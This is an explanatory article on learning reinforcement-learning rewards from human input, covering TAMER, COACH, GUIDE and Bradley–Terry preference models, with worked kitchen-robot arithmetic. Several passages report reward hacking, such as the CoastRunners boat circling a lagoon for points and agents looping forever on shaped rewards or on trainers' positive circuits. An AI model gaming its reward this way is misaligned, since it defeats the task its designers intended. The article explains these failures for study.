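# Learning Rewards from Human Scores, Demonstrations and Language Instead of Writing Them by Hand

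## Why learn a reward function instead of writing one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula before training begins. For more than two decades, researchers have also tried to learn it from human input. People score what the agent does, show it how to do the task, or say in ordinary words what they want, and an algorithm infers a reward from that input.

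Take a robot that has to move a cup from the kitchen table to the dishwasher. Its state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the robot stands, whether it holds the cup, whether the cup is whole. Its actions are gripping, walking a metre, running, and letting go. A policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The reward function attaches a number to each state and action. Suppose the designer writes 10 for a cup set down in the dishwasher, −50 for a broken cup and 0 for everything else. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

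G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and this example uses 0.9. A robot that grips the cup, walks three metres and lets go receives its reward of 10 on the fifth step, for a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56. Running covers the distance in one step, so the reward arrives on the third step, for a return of 8.10. If a running robot breaks one cup in ten as it sets it down, however, its average return is 0.9 × 8.10 − 0.1 × 40.5 = 3.24. Walking then has the higher return, so a learning algorithm that works properly will end with a policy that walks.

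If the penalty is −5 instead of −50, running averages 6.89 and walking still returns 6.56, so the best policy is to run, which breaks a tenth of the crockery. Walking becomes the better policy only when the penalty is larger than 9, and the designer can't tell from the kitchen whether the penalty for a broken cup should be above or below that. Under the reward hypothesis, a standard textbook doctrine, any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. But as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the hypothesis doesn't help anyone find the right numbers.

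### Loopholes

The cup reward's second weakness is that it is sparse. It stays at zero until the cup reaches the dishwasher or breaks, and a robot that starts by moving at random may practise for a very long time before either happens. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. If the robot gets 2 points each time it picks up the cup, picking it up once and delivering it returns 8.56. Repeatedly picking it up and putting it back on the table, forever, returns 10.53, so the best policy under the new formula never delivers the cup.

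OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them. Despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) classed this as a failure of reward shaping, because the points for targets had changed which policy was optimal. The learning algorithm had worked correctly, so a better one would not have helped.

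This is usually called reward hacking. Knox, Allievi and colleagues dislike the term in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

Potential-based shaping is a safe way to add intermediate rewards because it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential, a number for how promising it is. Each step then adds a reward of γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, holding the cup has potential 2, and not holding it has potential 0. Gripping the cup adds 1.8, and letting go one step later subtracts 2, which discounts to 1.8, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop. However, any errors in the original reward remain.

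Hand-written reward functions can be badly wrong, even in published work. Knox and colleagues took nine from research on self-driving cars and compared the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through a trip and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would earn a higher return by driving than by staying parked. (They excused one of the nine, which came from a racing game.) Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy crash penalty can teach a car that still drives badly never to leave the kerb. But they would rather start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training, than leave it too low in the final definition of the task.

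### How people actually choose the numbers

People usually write a reward function by guessing one, training an agent, looking at what it does and guessing again. All eight of the author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had done the same. They then watched people design rewards by trial and error.

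In one study, 30 participants each had an hour to design a reward for an agent in a toy world, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance per step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted one whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

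In one of the failed designs, the participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, the best state, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty, the worst. Because they considered avoiding thirst more important than being fed, they gave 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for fed but thirsty. This is a sensible ranking of states, but as a reward function it makes the optimal agent keep drinking forever, since drinking earns a safe 0.3 per step, while walking to the food risks being both hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned this way, ranking how good each state is, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. They regard this as the main cause of the invalid designs.

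A subtler fault was overfitting, where participants tuned the reward to their own learning set-up as much as to the task. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under some other standard algorithm.

The participants were mostly students, including some undergraduates, working under time pressure on a single toy problem, so the percentages may not apply to professional teams, although real problems also have more than four numbers to set. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, along with the returns that their current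 weights gave to each clip. Five worked with only this information. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on the results touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents reached 63%. The size of the gap is very uncertain with groups this small. Still, the score that helped was a measure of agreement with a person's judgements, and once those judgements exist, a computer can adjust the weights itself, as Muslimani and colleagues show in the second half of their paper.

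### Leaving the reward out

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that they could drive competently but could not write down a reward function for driving well. They would have had to give exact weights to following distance, pedestrians, speed, the kerb and a slight preference for the middle lane. Even when a goal is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), it is hard to write as a function of states that a computer can read.

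Researchers describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the starting states, the discount factor and the reward function R. Abbeel and Ng write an MDP without its reward function as MDP\R. It still includes the kitchen, the cup and the chance of a breakage, but no outcome counts as better than any other. A person has to supply that information, and can do so in three ways.

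To give scores, a person watches the robot and sends a number or presses a button for good or bad, as in the TAMER system from Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). To give a demonstration, they carry the cup themselves or steer the robot through the job, so that inverse reinforcement learning can infer their goal. To use language, they say that the cup goes in the dishwasher unbroken, or comment on what the robot did wrong.

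A person may be able to judge how well a task was done without being able to do it. Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, although someone who cannot fly may still see that a flight went badly. That person may be unable to explain why, and then a score is easier to give than advice.

Having a person give every reward directly is impractical because agents need far more practice than anyone can watch, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Instead, a learning algorithm can fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to a limited amount of human data. The model then supplies the reward on every step of practice. Fitting it is an ordinary supervised-learning problem, and developers can test the model by itself before an agent trains on it. None of this settles whether agents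 also find loopholes in learned rewards.

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons instead of scores or demonstrations. They showed people two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not tell. Comparisons have become one of the most common forms of feedback, and the one other forms are usually measured against. Like scoring, comparing requires only judgement, but the person does not have to keep a numerical scale consistent from one day to the next. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings, but that each one carries little information.

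### A formula for fallible choices

People slip, hesitate and disagree with themselves, so any method that infers a reward from their behaviour needs some model of error. The standard one treats the person as Boltzmann-rational. Faced with a set of options, they pick option c with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value V(c):

P(c) = exp(β·V(c)) / Σ exp(β·V(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options c′.

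β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming that the person comes within some margin of the best value on average, and as little else as possible.

Many kinds of human feedback can be treated as a choice from a set of options. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories that the person could have performed. For an instruction, they are all the sentences that the person could have said, and the value of a sentence is the average reward of the trajectories that fit it. Approval and disapproval can also be treated as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. However, nobody sees the full set of options in such cases, and a designer who assumes the wrong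 set will misread the person. For example, someone who carries a cup by the longer route may prefer that route, or may have found the shorter one blocked.

With a comparison both options are on the screen. The sum then has two terms, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first preferred) = exp(β·G₁) / (exp(β·G₁) + exp(β·G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(G₁ − G₂)))

Suppose one clip shows the robot walking straight to the dishwasher, with a return of 6.56, and the other shows it taking a two-step detour, with a return of 5.31. With β = 1, the exponentials are about 707 and 203, so the person picks the direct route with probability 707/910, or 78%. The probability rises to 98% with β = 3 and falls to 53% with β = 0.1.

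Learning a reward means running this calculation backwards. If people chose the direct route 78 times in 100, then with β = 1 the two returns must differ by about 1.27. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predicted returns make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between returns matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. They also found that the formula underestimates how often people make mistakes when one clip is far better, since some errors come from inattention. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 78% to 75% and caps predictions at 95%.

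The formula also assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. This may not always hold, because most participants in the food-and-water study ranked single moments instead.

### The kinds of cost

A learned reward replaces the designer's guesswork with other expenses, and the three sources spread them differently.

- Human time: the minutes people spend watching, judging, performing or writing, including the time it takes to understand the task.
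- Expertise: whether any passer-by will do, or only someone who can fly the helicopter.
- Labels: the number of separate scores, comparisons, demonstrations or sentences. This is not the same as time, because one demonstration may take as long as many button presses and also carry more information.
- Agent practice: the steps that the agent takes in the world or in a simulator while it learns. They are cheap in a video game and expensive on a robot that drops cups.
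- Pretraining data: the images, video and text behind any large model that the method borrows. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count such models as a source of rewards in their own right, set apart from human supervision, although people produced the data that went into them.

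## How does an agent learn from a person's running scores?

The standard method for learning from live scores is TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The person giving the scores, called the trainer, presses one key for +1 and another for −1, and can press several times to express a strong opinion. The agent receives no other reward.

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, treated this as a prediction problem. The agent fits a model, H(s, a), of the score that the trainer would give to action a in state s, and acts on the model's predictions. On every time step it goes through the same loop:

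1. It collects the trainer's score, h, since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the score that the model predicted and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
3. It predicts a score for each action now available and takes the action with the highest prediction.

This is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. In the early experiments, H was a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing the state and the action. The correction in the second step was

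w ← w + α·(h − w·x)·x

where x is the list of features, w the list of weights and α a small step size. Suppose the kitchen robot's model predicts 0.2 for running with the cup and 0 for walking. The robot runs, and the trainer presses "bad". The error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so with α = 0.1 and a single feature equal to 1, the prediction for running falls to 0.08. A second press brings it to −0.03, and the robot starts to walk.

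Most reinforcement-learning agents must sometimes try random actions to find better ones. A TAMER agent often doesn't need to, because a trainer who keeps pressing "bad" lowers the current action's predicted score until another action's is higher. Knox and Stone noted in 2009 that this doesn't work for actions whose value the trainer doesn't know.

When the trainer gives no score, the agent skips the update because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may be looking away, or may have left because the agent now does the job well. If silence counted as a score of zero, a well-trained agent would slowly unlearn what it had been praised for.

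### Why the agent doesn't add up future scores

A TAMER agent considers only the next score when choosing an action, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Maximising the return would instead mean choosing the action that leads to the largest sum of scores.

Knox and Stone assumed that trainers consider an action's consequences when they score it. The hand-written cup reward is 0 for the robot's first step towards the dishwasher, but a trainer can see that the step is good. Because each score already includes a forecast, adding up many scores would count the same future several times. Knox and Stone therefore wrote that H is not an exact replacement for a reward function. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nonetheless classes TAMER as reward replacement, because the predicted score takes the place of the task's reward. It distinguishes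 TAMER from COACH, a later method in which scores adjust the policy directly.

An agent that looks only one score ahead has a much easier learning problem, but its trainer has to micromanage it, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) admit in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*. The robot learns from the scores which way to walk from each spot in the kitchen, but not that the cup belongs in the dishwasher. If someone moves a chair into its path, the old scores may be useless. However, the trainer can teach anything the model can represent. For example, people taught a robot called Nexi both to follow them and to keep away from them.

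### Working out which action a score refers to

People take time to react, so their scores lag behind the agent's actions. The lag hardly mattered in Tetris, where Knox and Stone's agent placed less than one piece per second and the trainer could score each placement before the next. It was a serious problem in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed because its engine is too weak to drive straight up the steep hills on either side. The agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer pressed a key, it had already taken several more actions.

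Knox and Stone dealt with this by giving each recent step a credit, equal to the probability that the score was meant for it. Let p(t) be the probability density for a delay of t seconds between an action and its score. A step that began b seconds before the score arrived and ended e seconds before it gets the credit

c = ∫ p(t) dt, from t = e to t = b

For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, and that no other delay occurred. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that window and zero outside it. Suppose a score arrives just as a step ends:

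| Step | Seconds before the score | Part inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1 because Knox and Stone assumed that each score is aimed at exactly one step. They expected this assumption to be wrong at times but thought it would do little harm, since the credit is spread over neighbouring steps.

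The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds up the results, and uses the sum to make one correction. Suppose the car accelerated left during the two older steps and right during the two newer ones, and the model's only features are the two directions. The sum is 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. If all weights start at zero and α is 0.1, a press of "good" raises the weight for left by 0.075 and the weight for right by 0.025. Some of the credit goes to the wrong action, but most goes to the one the person was more likely praising.

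### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them well versed in artificial intelligence and four with no background in computer science. None knew how the agent learned. The model used 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of covered holes. By their third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned without a trainer:

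| Method | Lines at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two methods are forms of policy search, in which a program tries many policies and keeps varying the ones that clear the most lines. They learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but eventually performed thousands of times better than the human-trained agents.

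Most of the trainers stopped giving scores by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. This doesn't prove that they had reached the limit of their judgement. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning algorithm held the agent back, because it made small corrections of a constant size. They also thought that a weighted sum of these features might be able to express an excellent policy but be too crude to predict a person's scores. The three games also don't include each trainer's practice on two earlier agents.

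In Mountain Car the gap was smaller in both directions. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, where an episode is one attempt to reach the top. Knox and Stone counted the first agent as practice. They compared the human-trained agents with Sarsa, a reinforcement-learning algorithm known to do well on this problem. Sarsa received a reward of −1 for every time step until the car reached the goal. They tuned one version of it to do as well as possible over 3 episodes and another over 20. The human-trained agents beat the first version throughout and the second for about five episodes, after which the second caught up.

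Over all twenty episodes, the human-trained agents still wasted the fewest steps on average. Agents taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer-science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. The comparison favored Sarsa in one respect, because its learning curve leaves out the fifty or more rounds of trial runs used to tune it.

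In both tasks, agents trained on human scores learned faster at first. In Tetris they then levelled off at a low level of performance, while in Mountain Car, which is simple enough for either kind of agent to learn well, the autonomous agents caught up. Knox and Stone concluded that well-tuned autonomous agents were better at reaching the highest final performance, given many more trials.

### Deep TAMER

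A weighted sum of hand-picked features can't do much with raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, using only the screen images as input. The player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. At about 20 decisions per second, the agent could make hundreds of decisions before any pins fell.

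They trained the network to minimise a weighted squared loss:

loss = c·(H(s, a) − h)²

Here c is again the probability that the score was meant for that step. Deep TAMER moves the prediction for each recent step towards the score separately, with a strength proportional to c, whereas the original TAMER fits a single prediction for the blend of recent steps. Warnell and colleagues assumed that a score's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps per second, each score therefore applies to about 76 steps, with a weight of 0.013 each.

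A neural network normally needs far more data than a person can supply in 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of their system before anyone gave scores. This part, an encoder, learned to compress the two latest screen images, 51,200 numbers in all, into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild the images. It learned from screens recorded while an agent played at random, so it needed no human scores. They then froze the encoder and used the scores to train only a small network on top of it, with about 2,000 weights.

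The agent also reused each score many times. A replay buffer stored every score with the steps it might refer to. The agent updated its model whenever a new score arrived, about once every 25 steps, and also every 10 steps on a random sample from the buffer. Over 100 steps, it made about 14 updates while receiving about 4 new scores.

Nine people took part. Each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 scores. On average, the agents played better than their trainers after 7 minutes and better than a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their own trainers. As with the helicopter, people could recognise a good throw that they could not reliably make. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents learned nothing useful.

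In 2017, Deep TAMER's result on Bowling looked like a striking win over autonomous learning, because several deep reinforcement-learning agents had managed only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training. That lead was gone by 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57, which learned without scores from a person, reached about 250 points on Bowling and beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test. Agent57 needed vastly more practice, so Deep TAMER's remaining advantage is its short training time.

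How much a trainer helps also depends on how the game is set up. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used a modified version of Bowling in which the agent makes one decision per roll, choosing where to start the ball, when to steer it and in which direction. The pins fall right after that decision. Agents trained with human scores did about as well as agents trained without them. This suggests that trainers helped in the original game mainly by giving feedback during the long delay between an action and its result.

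### Learning from the long-term sum of scores

If an agent could safely add up a trainer's scores, the trainer could reward it for reaching the goal and let it find the route, instead of micromanaging. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) found that this is difficult because people tend to give more praise than criticism. As a result, an agent can often find a "positive circuit", a loop of actions whose scores add up to more than zero.

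Suppose a trainer gives the kitchen robot +1 for each of the five actions that deliver the cup, and −0.5 for putting the cup back on the table. With γ = 0.99, delivering the cup returns 4.90 and ends the task, while picking it up and putting it back forever returns 25.4. The robot therefore repeats the same loop as it did with the 2-point bonus for picking up the cup, although the trainer scored every action sensibly. With γ = 0.9, delivering the cup has the higher return, 4.10 compared with 2.89 for the loop.

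Knox and Stone tested this in a small grid world with 30 positions, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The scores of 86.6% of the trainers contained a positive circuit. Agents did best with a low γ, and their performance fell sharply as γ approached 1. Earlier projects had mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9 without explanation, whereas agents with a hand-written reward rarely use anything below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a score one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

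Their remedy was to send the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let it keep collecting scores. In the kitchen example, a robot that delivers one cup after another earns +1 on every action, for a return of 100, compared with 25.4 from the loop.

The algorithm they used, VI-TAMER, fits H exactly as before but then treats it as a reward function. It also keeps a value V(s) for each state, an estimate of the return from there on, and updates it with a standard planning method called value iteration:

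V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of H(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The algorithm went through all 30 states every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per move, so that its plans kept up with the trainer's latest scores. With γ = 0.99 in the version without an end, this was the first successful case of learning from long-term human reward. Knox and Stone also found evidence that a high γ helped trainers convey where the goal was, not just the moves that led there.

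However, VI-TAMER needs to know the transition probabilities, and no computer can sweep through every state of a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that mostly updated the states near the agent, as algorithms for larger problems do. It performed worse, even when the task had no end. The cause again appeared to be the surplus of praise.

### Adding the task's own reward

Trainers also get tired. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people in several TAMER studies gave many scores early on and very few later. The researchers filmed the faces of 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, as they trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. During these sessions the agents learned only from key presses, but in a later simulation an agent learned from scores that a neural network had predicted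 from the trainers' expressions.

If the task has a reward of its own, even a sparse one, the agent can keep learning from it after the trainer has left. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, had the agent learn two functions separately. One is H, fitted to the trainer's scores as in Deep TAMER. The other is Q(s, a), the expected return from the task's own reward, which it learns by deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

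α_Q·Q(s, a) + α_H·H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_H is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps it is 0.37, and eventually the agent relies on the task's reward alone. The trainer speeds up the early search without limiting the final policy.

Arakawa and colleagues compared the methods in a small maze and a taxi game. When the scores ended after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to improve. They also tried adding the scores to the task's reward. This helped when every score came immediately, but did no better than ignoring the trainer when scores came late. The trainer in all these comparisons was a program that gave +1 whenever the agent got closer to its target and −1 otherwise, with some scores delayed or missing. A real person took part only in a demonstration, in which a toy car learned to get through a maze from the person's facial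 expressions, even though the software misread about 15% of them.

### Recent systems

Research on live scores has continued on a modest scale. In Zhang and colleagues' system, GUIDE, the trainer scored every step between −1 and 1 by moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale instead of pressing keys. The system shifted each score to allow for the trainer's delay, assumed to be a fixed one or two seconds depending on the game, and added it to the task's own reward. A neural network learned to imitate the trainer's scores and took over the scoring after ten minutes.

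Fifty people who knew nothing about the games or the algorithm trained agents on Bowling and two maze games, one about finding a treasure and one about catching a fleeing opponent. In the mazes, GUIDE raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same learning algorithm without human scores, and matched that algorithm's success rate in half the time. GUIDE also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by a wide margin, but that version had no access to the task's reward, so the gap doesn't show that GUIDE made better use of the scores.

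GUIDE does add up future scores, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In the mazes, the agent can't build up a positive total by circling or lingering, because it loses 1 point at every step and no score exceeds 1.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the scores from those 50 people but changed what happens after the trainer leaves. They turned the scores into comparisons and fitted a reward model to those with the Bradley–Terry formula, rather than fitting a model to the scores directly. To make the comparisons, they took ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and formed all 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counted as preferred, unless the scores differed by less than 5% of the full range, which counted as a tie. The reasoning was that a trainer's standards may shift over ten minutes but are unlikely to change much within five seconds.

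With scores from the 15 people who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With scores from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in the treasure game. Ji and Chen then combined the votes of all 50 reward models on each pair and trained a new reward model on the result. Agents trained with this model did best in every game, and in both mazes they even beat agents trained with a dense reward that experts had written by hand. For each maze game, the new model drew on ten minutes of scoring from each of the 50 people, or more than eight hours in total.

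## What do human scores measure, and how consistent are they?

Suppose someone presses "good" as the kitchen robot sets off with the cup. They may mean that the step was good in itself, that it will lead to a good result, or that the robot is doing better than usual. The key press is the same in each case, but a learning algorithm has to be designed around one meaning, and what the robot learns depends on that choice.

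If a score is an immediate reward, the agent should add up future scores as it would any other reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm by Pilarski and colleagues that did this, counting each press as +0.5 or −0.5 and no press as 0. The algorithm learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent and worse ones otherwise. If a score is a long-term value, as TAMER assumes, it already accounts for future rewards, and the agent only has to take the action with the highest predicted score.

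The survey also covers Advise, an algorithm that treats each score as a vote on whether an action is the right one. Advise ignores how strong the praise was and computes

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

C is the probability that any single vote is correct, and Δ is the number of "right" votes minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8, three votes for an action and one against give a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, that the action is right. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so a trainer who keeps making the same mistake will push the probability towards the wrong answer.

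### Praise for improvement

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that trainers compare an action with what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from state s onward.

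The kitchen robot can run with the cup, for an average return of 3.24, walk with a two-step detour, for 5.31, or walk straight to the dishwasher, for 6.56. Treat each of these as a single action. The advantage of the detour then depends on the robot's habits:

| What the robot currently does | V | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 3.24 | +2.07 |
| Takes the detour four times in five, otherwise runs | 4.90 | +0.41 |
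| Always takes the detour | 5.31 | 0 |
| Always walks straight there | 6.56 | −1.25 |

A trainer who scores this way praises the detour while the robot still runs, stops praising it once it is a habit, and objects to it after the robot has learned the direct route. Under TAMER's interpretation, the detour should get the same score at each stage.

MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. People scored each step on a slider from −50, for punishment, to 50, for praise. Before scoring, they learned that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and watched it behave that way twice. A bad dog walked through the green cells, an alright dog took a needlessly long way round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt every dog took the long way round, so all the trainers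 scored an identical first step. Its average score was 9.8 from trainers with a bad dog, −18.3 from those with an alright dog and −10.8 from those with a good dog.

So the same step earned praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before. But the advantage formula doesn't fit all the numbers. An agent that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people clearly punished the alright dogs for doing what they had always done. People may have been comparing each dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past.

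### COACH

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), doesn't fit a model of the scores at all. It changes the policy directly. After a score f, it adjusts the policy's weights θ by

Δθ = α·f·∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α is a small step size, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the scores equal the advantage, this is an ordinary policy-gradient method, and it converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

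The learner also has to work out which actions a score refers to. COACH allows about 0.2 seconds for the trainer's reaction time, then applies the score to the steps before that, giving older steps less weight. In a test on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the weight halved about every half second for scores of +1 and −1. The trainer could also give a score of +4, for which the weight took nearly four minutes to halve, to reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

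MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the two that combined several skills, partly because it kept forgetting. Praise can also lower the score that TAMER predicts for an action. If a burst of praise for standing still has raised the prediction to 5 and the trainer then presses "good" once, the error is 1 − 5 = −4, so the prediction falls. The researchers produced this effect on the robot, which drove off after a single reward for staying put. By contrast, any praise under COACH strengthens the action. The comparison was informal, and its only trainer was a co-author of COACH who knew how to exploit its features.

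A drawback of COACH is that it produces a policy but no reward function that could train another agent. If trainers' scores measure improvement, no fixed reward function can reproduce them, because the detour would need a reward of +2.07, 0 and −1.25 at different times.

Ji and Chen suspected a similar shift in the scores from the GUIDE experiments. They used an image model to group similar moments of play and found that the same person often scored moments in the same group very differently, especially in the two maze games. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. But the plots don't show when people gave each score, so the spread could also come from noise or from differences between moments that the image model missed.

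People sometimes use scores apparently to suggest what a learner should do next, rather than to judge what it has done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants could attach a score to a particular object and were told these scores were feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 scored the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, apparently to hint that the robot should pick it up next. TAMER and COACH would both treat such a hint as feedback on whatever the robot had just done.

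### Too much praise

In the same cake study, 69.8% of scores were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain the positive bias. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or stopped criticizing it because criticism had no visible effect. Knox and Stone found the same bias in 45 of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines per game.

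Scores that are too high can give an agent that adds them up a reason never to finish its task. Suppose a trainer's scores are all 0.5 too high and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Over the five steps it takes to deliver the cup, the excess adds 0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁵)/(1 − 0.99) = 2.45 to the return. If the robot never delivers the cup, the excess adds 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. To offset this difference, the return from delivering the cup would have to be at least 47.55 higher than the return from never delivering it, under the correct scores.

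Knox and Stone showed how common the problem is by reusing reward models fitted to 19 people's scores in Mountain Car. With γ = 1, the agents trained on all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99 so did 18 of the 19. The people had originally been training agents that looked only one score ahead, so they had no reason to avoid such loops. In the grid world, 32 people trained agents that did look further ahead, and the reward models of 25 of them still contained a loop with a positive total. (With the ten people whose agents looked only one score ahead, the total was 35 of 42, or 83.3%; the 86.6% given earlier comes from the paper's own summary.)

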